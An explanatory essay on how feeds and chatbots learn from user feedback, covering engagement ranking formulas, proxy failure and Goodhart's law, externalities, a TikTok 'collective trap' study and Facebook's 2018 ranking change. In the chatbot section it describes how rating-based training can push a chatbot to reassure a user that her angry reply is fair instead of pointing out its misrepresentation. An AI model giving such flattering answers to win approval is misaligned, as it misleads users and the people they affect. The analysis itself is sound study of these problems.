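# Immediate satisfaction, community goals and deliberation in systems that learn from user feedback

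## What do feedback-driven systems learn from, and whose goals do they serve?

A feedback-driven system is software that adjusts its behaviour to increase some measured response from its users. The feeds on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X are familiar examples. The software picks a few dozen posts out of thousands, records what each person does with them, and uses that record to pick the next batch. AI chatbots are a newer example, since companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. In both cases, the response comes quickly and from one person at a time. It may or may not match what that person would want after some thought, or what would be good for the street or country they live in.

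Engineers call the software behind a feed a recommender system. Early ones asked people what they liked. GroupLens, which helped readers sort through the many posts on the Usenet discussion boards in the 1990s, let them rate each post with one keystroke, and Netflix used stars. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI. So designers turned to clicks and purchases, which required no extra effort from the user. Such signals are called engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or the seconds spent looking at it.

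Services have a commercial reason to keep ranking by engagement, since they need people to use them and this kind of ranking seems to keep people around. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) pooled the knowledge of staff from seven large platforms. Several of these platforms had run long experiments in which some users got a roughly chronological feed. Those users spent less time on the service and were more likely to leave it. On Twitter, people in the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

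### How a feed puts posts in order

X (formerly Twitter) publishes its ranking code, which makes it the easiest large feed to describe. X (2026) sets out the steps in the notes to its May release. Software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then takes the user's history of likes, replies and so on, and predicts for each remaining post how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it or block its author. A short formula turns the predictions into one number:

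Score = Σ (weight × P(action))

P(action) is the predicted probability of an action, and the sum runs over all actions. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Cunningham and colleagues describe this linear form as typical of the industry, though a full ranking function often has hundreds of extra terms.

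The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays Business Insider's reading of the August code, which gives weights of 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the same code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not counts of what other people have done, so one reply is not worth ten likes. Rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise barely affect the score. A report, for instance, has a weight of −234. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the score falls by about 0.023, which roughly cancels a 5% chance of a like.

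The system then adjusts the summed score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75%.

Ranking weights change, so any list of them needs a date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, on the 2023 code, found no sign that Twitter predicted passive behaviour such as lingering over a post, and welcomed this because people linger over trashy posts they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a post by Mick, a user who reads each release, the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 by late 2026.

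A smaller case makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a neighbourhood forum scores each post as

Score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment)

and has two new posts to place. One is a quarrel about parking, the other a notice of a meeting about flood defences.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 + 5 × 0.20 = 1.05 |
| Flood-meeting notice | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30 |

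The quarrel ranks first, with three and a half times the notice's score. Likes alone would reverse the order, since out of a thousand readers, 200 would like the notice and only 50 the quarrel. The quarrel wins because a comment counts as much as 5 likes, but it would still win at any weight above about 0.83, where the two posts tie.

Nothing in this forum has malfunctioned, and the predictions may be exactly right. Somebody made the reasonable decision to treat comments as a sign of a lively forum, without anyone deciding that parking matters more than floods. Partnership on AI traces many of the problems with recommenders to this kind of mismatch between an idea and the measurement used for it. Clickbait is the standard example. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the story was valuable, so publishers learned to write headlines that attracted clicks.

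### How a chatbot learns from ratings

A chatbot has no stock of posts to rank. It composes its answers, so training has to shape the composing. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They generate two or more answers to the same question, ask people which is better, and use many such comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number r. The usual rule for fitting it is

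P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that the answer people choose more often gets the higher number. If raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A's number should end up about 0.4 above B's; at 90% the gap is about 2.2. Developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The number that training pushes upwards is the reward signal, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human ratings are only one ingredient today. Companies also reward models for passing automatic tests, such as whether a program runs, and for answers that another model judges to fit written principles.

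Predicted approval has the same role in training a chatbot that predicted comments have in the forum. Suppose one of the residents in the parking quarrel asks a chatbot whether her angry reply is fair. The chatbot could assure her that it is, or tell her that her second sentence misrepresents the neighbour. If raters prefer reassurance 60–40 in cases like hers, training will push the chatbot towards reassurance, and the neighbour has no say because he is not in the conversation.

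The comparison with a feed is imperfect, because a rater who reads two answers and picks one is exercising some judgement, while a person scrolling past a post may not be. A rating is therefore arguably better evidence of what someone thinks is good. But raters usually give it within minutes of reading, before anyone has acted on the advice and seen the result.

### Four possible targets

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe the task for recommender systems as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, designers and society as a whole. A user's own goals also change with time and reflection, and it helps to distinguish four targets.

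**Immediate satisfaction** is how much a person likes an item or an answer at the moment of receiving it. The person can report it immediately with a rating. Behaviour only hints at it, since someone who types a furious comment has engaged without being pleased. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the users' values on a standard scale, then examined two feeds for each person: posts from accounts the person follows, and the "For You" feed that X's software fills. The software was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed if they clashed with the user's values than if they matched them. People can have good reasons to read what they disagree with, so a clash does not prove that the user would rather not see the post, but it does make it hard to treat every reply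 as a sign that the user wants more posts like it.

**Reflective preference** is what a person wants after more time, information and thought. Stray and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of what they saw and did over the past month, giving them time to think, and then asking how well it matched their goals. A resident who did this might find that she had spent an hour on the parking quarrel and wish she had spent five minutes on the flood notice.

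**Long-term individual benefit** is whether a person's life goes better over months or years, in areas such as health, knowledge or friendships. Users can report only part of this. A resident who never saw the notice, for example, cannot regret missing it. Outside evidence is therefore needed, such as the comparison advocated by the engineering body IEEE, which measures people's well-being before and after a change to a product and compares the difference with that in a group of non-users.

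**Community goals** belong to a group as a whole, such as accurate shared knowledge, civil relations or a street that is ready for a flood. No single member's satisfaction measures them. The evidence comes from many people, often after the event, and might include meeting attendance, the number of houses with sandbags, or a survey of the whole street, including households that have never opened the forum. Non-users matter because a system can affect them without collecting a signal from them. For example, navigation software can please each driver with a short cut while filling a quiet neighbourhood with traffic. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) adds that individual values often play out over a shorter time than societal ones, and that focusing only on individual well-being may leave society worse off.

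The four often agree. A post that reunites a family with its lost cat pleases readers at once, and nobody regrets it later. When the four conflict, community goals are harder to judge than immediate satisfaction, because nobody can speak for the whole street with the authority each resident has on whether she enjoyed a post. Residents may well disagree about whether flood defences deserve more attention than parking.

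### What platforms measure, and what they are trying to raise

Cunningham and colleagues sort the signals that platforms use into six classes. The examples below come from the imaginary forum, and the last column gives the target that each signal seems most closely related to.

| Signal | What it records | Example | Nearest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a person keeps choosing to come back | A resident opens the forum on 12 days this month | Long-term individual benefit, loosely |
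| Engagement | An action on an item | A comment on the quarrel | Immediate satisfaction, loosely |
| Quality score | A score for the item itself, whoever is looking | A classifier marks the notice as informative | Depends on who sets the standard |
| Item survey | An answer about one item | "Was this post worth your time?" | Immediate satisfaction, or reflective preference if the question comes later |
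| User survey | An answer about the service or the person's attitudes overall | "Does the forum keep you informed?" | Reflective preference |
| User control | A setting that changes what the person sees in future | Muting the word "parking" | Reflective preference, in part |

The signals these systems learn from are sometimes a poor match for the goals they are meant to serve. People return to habits they regret, so retention is weak evidence of benefit. Engagement data are plentiful, but a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the activity. Surveys can reach a random sample, but each one covers only a small part of what people see. Quality scores come closest to community goals because they do not depend on the viewer's reaction, though the company usually writes the standard they are based on.

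Companies use these signals at different levels, so the claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels. A company has top-line goals, such as daily active users or revenue. Its teams have goals over six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout group of users who did not receive the new features. Engineers decide whether to launch a particular change based on a test that typically runs for one or two weeks. The weights in the ranking formula are the lowest level. The forum's owners might want households to still be using it next year, in which case the 5 in front of P(comment) is somebody's guess about how comments contribute to that goal.

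Such guesses are hard to check. The workshop participants knew of no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise long-term retention, because experiments have to be large and long, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. Short tests can also mislead. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the holdout group. An engineer who had run only a two-week test might well have dropped the change.

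The top-line goal is the company's, and neither revenue nor daily users is among the four targets. Executives often describe broader aims. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub* (2026), quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, as wanting a system that people like, trust and find fair. Trust and fairness are not among the actions that X lists in its notes, so they can affect the score only to the extent that likes, replies and reports reflect them.

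### Deliberation

If clicks cannot settle what a community wants, one proposal is to have its members deliberate, which means weighing information, reasons and each other's views before they judge. One person can do something similar alone, as the resident does when she looks back over her month. This is individual deliberation, and it produces a reflective preference. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) starts from this individual sense, taken from Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's will as the last desire or aversion before deliberation ends in action. In collective deliberation, which is what the word usually means on its own, several people exchange reasons. The car owners hear from the household that flooded last winter, and that household hears why the parking matters. They may still disagree, but each has had to consider consequences for others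 that privately reviewing their own feed would probably never bring up.

The term "deliberative alignment" has two meanings. Konya and colleagues use it for steering institutions and AI systems by what people want after careful thought. OpenAI later gave the same name to a training method in which a model learns to reason over written safety rules before it answers. That method involves no exchange of reasons among people, and it is not deliberation in either sense above.

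## Why can a group lose when each member gets what they respond to?

Even if the neighbourhood forum works as designed and shows every resident more of the posts she responds to, the street can end up worse off. Residents may respond on impulse to posts they later wish they had skipped. Their responses may be a decent guide to what is good for the street, but become a worse one once the software pushes hard to increase them. Or each resident may benefit from what she reads, both in the moment and on reflection, while it harms her neighbours. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, a reminder to take a break might reduce impulsive responses without reducing the harm to neighbours.

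### Impulse against reflection

Ranking by behaviour assumes that what people choose shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop only that assumption. The company that runs their imaginary platform wants its users to be as well off as possible, but it can only observe how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely assume that the guest wanted more.

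Their user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through items one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it still has a use for more.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
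- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still has a use for another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A visit then has two phases. During the useful phase, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and the phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the reflective self has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring no value and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives

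Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit. If the expected benefit is negative, it stays away, and the session length is zero.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user gets five useful items on average, each with a net gain of 1. Without impulse, a visit would be worth 5. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish.

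| p | Useful items | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| 0.833 (5/6) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14, if the user came | −4 |

In the company's records, sessions grow from 6 items to 9 to 10, which looks like steady success. But just past p = 5/6, the user stops coming, so the 14-item session never happens. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. They liken this to heavy users who announce one day that they are deleting their accounts.

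Measuring session length more carefully would not help. Suppose the company starts from the first row, with sessions of 6 items, and tests two changes. One raises p to 0.8, which makes posts more moreish. The other raises q to 0.875, which keeps posts useful for longer. Both lengthen sessions to 9 items, but the first cuts the user's benefit from 4 to 1, while the second raises it from 4 to 7. An engineer who sees only the session lengths would have no reason to prefer one change over the other.

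A post that hooks people may also be a better post, so moreishness is not always bad. If the value of an item were 2 + p rather than a constant 2, the user's benefit would rise from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then fall to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are longest. A company that raised p to lengthen sessions would help users up to p = 0.55, but would then go far past that point and lose them all of the benefit.

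The model is not based on data, and nobody has used it to estimate p for a real feed. It also assumes that the user is remarkably good at predicting how long she will stay. If she underestimates this, she might keep visiting at p = 0.9 and lose 4 each time, and the company would never get the warning that her leaving would have given it. The model also relies on the judgement, though a reasonable one, that the reflective self is always right about what was worth doing.

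Still, the model makes impulse look fairly tractable, because the user knows the missing information. At p = 0.8 she wanted five items and got nine, and the company could ask her how long she had meant to stay. It could also look for indirect signs, such as longer sessions with fewer visitors, or many people leaving as soon as a break reminder interrupts them.

### When a measure stops tracking the goal

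Kleinberg and colleagues also find that engagement can mislead even when users show no weakness of will. Content can hold people longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos teaches what one short video could have covered. The viewer chooses sensibly at every step, and the mistake is to treat time spent as a measure of how much the videos helped.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The evidence that a measure works usually comes from a time when nobody was trying to raise it. Before the forum ranked posts by predicted comments, the posts with many comments may well have been the valuable ones. But software that searches thousands of posts for those likely to attract comments will also find posts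 that attract them for other reasons, and the harder it searches, the more of those it finds.

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) built a small simulation of this process. A simulated person walks around a grid of squares with five needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physical needs such as shelter, then safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). Every need becomes a little less satisfied at each step. The person looks for a square that serves their most basic unmet need and stays there until that need is fully met or a more basic one becomes pressing. Each square has a salience, which is how strongly it attracts the person, and a rate at which it actually satisfies the need. If several squares serve the same need, the person goes to the most salient one.

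At the start, the most attractive squares were also the most satisfying. An optimisation program then varied the number, salience and satisfaction rate of the squares for belonging. When Lehman set it to increase flourishing, measured by how many needs the person was meeting, engagement rose too, because the person spent less time wandering. When he set it to increase engagement, both rose for a while, but then flourishing fell as engagement kept rising. The program had filled the grid with squares that were very attractive but slow to satisfy. A person who needed belonging would go to one of these and stay so long that a more basic need became pressing before she could get to esteem.

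Lehman describes the results as intuitive given the assumptions, and that seems right, since letting attraction and satisfaction vary separately already allows engagement and flourishing to diverge. The order of events is more instructive, because the two rose together before they diverged. An engineer who checked early on might have taken this as a reason to optimize harder for engagement.

A theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a more general reason to expect trouble. Suppose people care about L attributes of the world, but the proxy, the measure used in place of their real goal, covers only J of them, where J is less than L. Suppose also that resources are limited and that the proxy rises whenever any attribute it covers rises. If optimisation then settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser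 could still get a higher score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to one the proxy covers, so it would not have settled.

For example, suppose a volunteer moderator has ten hours a week for the forum. She spends two starting discussions and four checking notices for mistakes, and has four to spare. The value of each activity is the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hour does more good than the tenth. The forum's owners then start to judge her by the number of comments, which depends only on the discussions.

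| Hours on discussions | Hours on checking | Value to the street |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.41 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first she uses her spare hours for discussions, and the street benefits. Once those run out, she has to take every extra hour from checking. The number of comments rises with each row of the table, but the street ends slightly worse off than it began.

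How much the group loses depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some further conditions, optimisation will leave well-being below any given level if the attribute's minimum is low enough. The street loses little if unchecked notices are merely dull, but it could lose a great deal if one of them gives the wrong date for a flood.

Including everything that matters in the proxy should help, but *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same framework, finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it covers every attribute people care about. A proxy can include an attribute and still value it wrongly. The paper illustrates this with a deliberately extreme proxy that gives its highest score to the state people like least. Under weak optimisation, the probabilities of different states fluctuate.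 As optimisation gets stronger, nearly all of the probability ends up at the worst state.

Real feeds are some way from these limits. X's formula subtracts points for blocks and reports, many companies keep holdout groups, and staff can overrule a metric they distrust. The theorems describe where unrestrained optimisation ends, but give no estimate of how far any real feed has moved towards that point.

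Asking better questions can partly fix a bad proxy. If the forum's owners asked residents whether the notices were accurate, anyone who had caught a mistake could report it. But most residents wouldn't know, so somebody would have to check the notices against the facts. The answers would also become a new proxy. A moderator under pressure to get better answers might learn to write notices that look reliable, which takes less time than making them reliable.

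### Costs that fall on other people

Even if the company knows exactly what each person would want after careful thought and supplies it, the group can still lose, because what one person gets can affect others. Economists call an effect on someone outside a transaction an externality.

Imagine a group with 100 members and a supply of posts that make fun of the next street. Reading one is worth +1 to the reader, and she would say the same a month later. It also makes her a bit ruder and less trusting, which costs each of the other 99 members 0.02. If she is the only reader, she gains 1 and the others lose 1.98 between them. If all 100 members read one, each of them ends up with

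1 − 99 × 0.02 = −0.98

and all of them would have been better off, at zero, if nobody had read anything.

Nobody in this group is acting on impulse, and the company has measured each reader's benefit correctly. Each member is better off by 1 if she reads, whatever the other 99 do. In a survey, all 100 would truthfully answer yes to "Was this post worth your time?" Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

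Whether a post harms the group also depends on the group's size, even if each reader responds to it in the same way. With 20 members, every reader has a net gain of 0.62. At 51 members the gains and losses cancel out, and in larger groups everyone loses.

Members who care about one another can still make choices that leave the group worse off. A member who gave her neighbours' losses half the weight of her own would still read the post, since 1 − 0.5 × 1.98 = +0.01. She would also need to know about the losses, and a loss of 0.02 is probably too small for anyone to notice, let alone trace to a particular post.

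In principle, the company could include the cost in its formula by subtracting 1.98 from the post's value to each reader. But it would need a source for that figure other than the reader's own response. Someone would also have to decide that ruder relations with the next street are a cost, and some members may disagree because they think the next street deserves the rudeness.

This problem is different from short-sightedness, and two recent papers on AI distinguish them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, treat the period over which a chatbot's effects should count and the people whose interests should count as separate choices. They argue that training and testing centre almost entirely on the individual user, so a system can please each user while weakening the stock of facts that people share. Chang (2026), in *Architectural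 Wisdom*, criticises engagement objectives for having both too short a time horizon and too narrow a circle of people. Lengthening the time horizon does not add anyone else's interests to the objective. If the company chose each member's posts by what would serve that member best over ten years, the group of 100 would still be at −0.98.

### Would students pay to switch off TikTok for everyone?

Those numbers are invented, but Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in real valuations. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports their experiments with more than 1,000 US college students, which measured what four weeks of TikTok or Instagram were worth to them. Researchers usually measure this by asking how much money a person would want to give up the service, which assumes that everybody else stays. A student may want $50 because she loves TikTok, or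 because she would hate to be the only one without it.

The researchers say that a student is in a trap if she chooses to use the platform when others do, but would be better off if nobody used it. To test for this, they asked students about three situations. In the first, the student alone would deactivate her account. In the second, she would decide whether to deactivate after the researchers had offered every other participating student at her university money to do so. In the third, a single choice would deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including hers.

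A computer drew an offer at random, and a student would receive it only if it was higher than the lowest sum she had said she would accept. This was meant to encourage honest answers, since overstating that sum could not increase her payment but might make her miss a deal she would have liked. A series of choices between two options narrowed each answer to a $20 range.

| What the average user wanted | TikTok | Instagram |
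|---|---|---|
| To deactivate alone | To receive $55 | To receive $47 |
| To deactivate after the others had an offer to do so | To receive $39 | To receive $37 |
| To deactivate everyone, including herself | To pay $24 | To pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for the joint switch-off. Non-users would pay even more on average, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram sample included only 25 non-users. People's answers varied widely around the averages. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the median TikTok user would pay $10, while the median Instagram user would want to be paid $10. The case for a trap is therefore much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram.

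Comparing leaving alone with leaving together gives a rough dollar value for being left out. If the average user values TikTok at −$24 compared with a campus without it, and still wants $55 to leave on her own, then being off TikTok while the others stay on must be worth about −$79 to her. For Instagram the figure is −$53. On this reading, the usual method counts the pain of exclusion as enjoyment of the product. The students' own explanations support this reading. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked users who would rather the platform did not exist why they kept using it. The main reason was fear of missing out for 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok.

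Getting everyone to agree to leave probably wouldn't be enough. When others merely had an offer to leave, users still wanted money to follow them (the $39 in the table). Their answers turned negative only when one choice covered everybody, so the World Happiness Report (2026) simplifies slightly when it describes students' answers as flipping once others in their community also give up the platforms. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may like being among the few with access, or may value the platform more as a source of information than as a place to meet people. If so, an agreement to leave would give each student a reason to break it, just as a member of the group of 100 would still gain by reading when nobody else did.

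Fear of missing out is also different from the impulse in the two-selves model. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, takes the finding to show that platforms can keep people without addicting them, by making it worse to leave than to stay. (Donaldson's figures of $59 and $28 for TikTok match the October 2023 draft by Bursztyn and colleagues, which later versions revised to $55 and $24.) The study's design supports this interpretation. A student who wanted help with self-control could have got it by deactivating alone, because she would lose her payment if she went back. Yet about nine in ten users wanted to be paid to deactivate alone. Poor self-control could reduce the amount they asked for, but it does not readily explain why so many would pay for a deactivation that included everyone else.

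There are several objections to the study, most of which appear in the paper itself. One is that participants selected themselves. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a possible deactivation, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Women were also overrepresented. The dollar averages are therefore a poor guide to students in general, although even among the Instagram users who refused, a large minority said they would prefer a world without it.

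A more awkward problem is that the joint switch-off never happened. The researchers told students that they would carry it out at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students, but their recruitment panel covered only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. They acknowledge that this came close to deception. On average, the Instagram participants put the chance of reaching the target at 45%. Reassuringly, those who thought it more likely did not value the joint switch-off any less, but people can still offer more money when they are unsure they will have to pay it.

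The answer scales differed as well. Since anyone can leave a platform for free, the price for leaving alone could not go much below zero, while the price for the joint switch-off could go as low as −$200. Careless answers might therefore have pushed the two averages apart. To check, the researchers assumed that everyone who wanted no payment for leaving alone valued the platform at −$210. The average value under the usual method was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the change of sign remained even under this very harsh assumption.

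A general dislike of technology companies, or of other people's phone habits, is unlikely to explain the students' choices, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, the average user wanted a substantial payment before switching off everyone's. But a student might still think that TikTok is bad for her classmates and be willing to pay for their sake, without feeling trapped herself. The simpler survey question also gave less consistent results. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for four weeks without it on campus. For Instagram, more users would prefer a world without it (57%) than would pay for four weeks without it on campus (46%).

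The evidence suggests that many students in the sample were probably using TikTok partly because others were, and would probably have welcomed a joint break. It doesn't support a precise figure for users in general. It also concerns whether a platform exists, not how it ranks posts, so a different ranking might weaken the trap or have no effect on it.

It does, however, give another reason, besides regretted habits, to doubt that retention is a sign of benefit. A company can keep more people by improving its service or by making life worse for those who leave, and no one could tell which from the retention figures alone. As examples of the second, Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok hiding comments, and X blocking full threads, for people without an account. They favour rules against features that mainly harm non-users, and voluntary arrangements for groups to take time off together. Some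 of them have founded a company, Nomo, that organises such breaks. They are doubtful about broad restrictions for adults, since many users do benefit.

### Which of these could better questions cure?

Asking students individually about a joint switch-off revealed a wish that no record of their scrolling contained. But no student could fulfil that wish by changing her own settings. For each cause, the table shows whether it would be enough to ask people better questions individually and give each person what they asked for.

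| Cause | Example from the forum | Would better questions to individuals cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse against reflection | A resident spends an hour on the parking quarrel and wishes she had spent five minutes | Largely, if she can say what she wanted and the feed follows her answer |
| Proxy failure | Comments go up while nobody checks the notices | In part. Residents can report what they notice, but some facts need outside checks, and the answers can become a new target |
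| Effects on others | Everyone enjoys mocking the next street, and relations suffer | No. Questions can reveal that members would prefer a joint change, but someone still has to weigh their gains and losses and make the change for everyone |

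## What happened when Facebook optimised for interaction?

In January 2018 Facebook made much the same choice as the imaginary neighbourhood forum, but for around two billion people. It changed its News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the app, to favour posts likely to start conversations. In 2020 its staff tested a feed that took account of whether users thought a post was bad for the world. Outsiders know far more about these two decisions than about most changes to a feed, because employees leaked internal documents about them.

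Much of the evidence came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager whose collection of more than 1,300 internal documents reached the US Congress and journalists in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the documents that the news site Gizmodo has published. For many of the others, the public has only journalists' quotations and summaries. Such memos are good evidence of what staff believed and what managers decided, but weaker evidence of the feed's effects, since nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. Researchers have also published studies of public Facebook posts, which others can check, but these studies do not show what appeared in anybody's feed.

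### A goal meant to serve communities

According to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that his product teams would shift their focus from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". NDTV's *Facebook Updates News Feed to Make Friends a Priority* links the change to another of his priorities, strengthening communities in the real world. Users would see fewer posts from businesses, brands and media, and those that remained were supposed to encourage meaningful interactions too. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but thought the time would be more valuable.

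The leaked records also show a business motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never established the cause of the decline, but suspected that professional video was part of it. The two motives are compatible, and one employee argued in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Facebook was now using a single number, the amount of interaction, to represent the health of both its communities and its business.

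Staff had just over a month to decide how to calculate it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, CNN's account of the leaked notes, describes how they went about it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used these to predict how many more posts of their own people would write. The points therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting. This was the scale for the first half of 2018:

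| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "love" or "angry"), or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an RSVP, but their other figures match. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor that depended on how close the two people were, with 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word comment from a stranger therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, whether it was an insult or a note of sympathy. On the neighbourhood forum, raising the weight of a comment from 5 to 30 would increase the parking quarrel's score from three and a half times the flood notice's to about seven and a half times.

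The survey respondents had cared more about whom they interacted with than about how, and the multipliers reflect this. But Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments. People who value comments from friends may not value an argument under a news story. Facebook's spokeswoman replied that the new metric was not a "sea change", since the company had counted likes, comments and shares before. She added that the company had run three tests at different strengths before the launch.

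The change worked for a while by the company's main measures. According to internal notes, it increased interaction between users and the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts differ on whether people spent more time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the note Metz read lists an increase in the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook.

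Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse. By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for these interactions was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

### Publishers and parties change what they post

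In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while articles about animals and self-care were struggling. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

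Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. (Topix, a site known for its local community forums, lost 53%, although the change was meant to strengthen communities.) But a Facebook researcher who looked into the complaint that November found some support for it. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher also checked 13 other popular publishers and domains, and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments led to more clicks, since an upsetting story may attract both clicks and angry comments.

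Political parties made similar complaints, which two Facebook researchers collected in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they were stuck in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers heard much the same from Taiwan and India. Many parties worried about the long-term effects on democracy. If the parties were right about the incentives, they were in a prisoner's dilemma like that of the 100 readers.

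The parties' testimony is suggestive, but it doesn't measure Facebook's effect. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that has turned nasty has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which alone might explain the rise.

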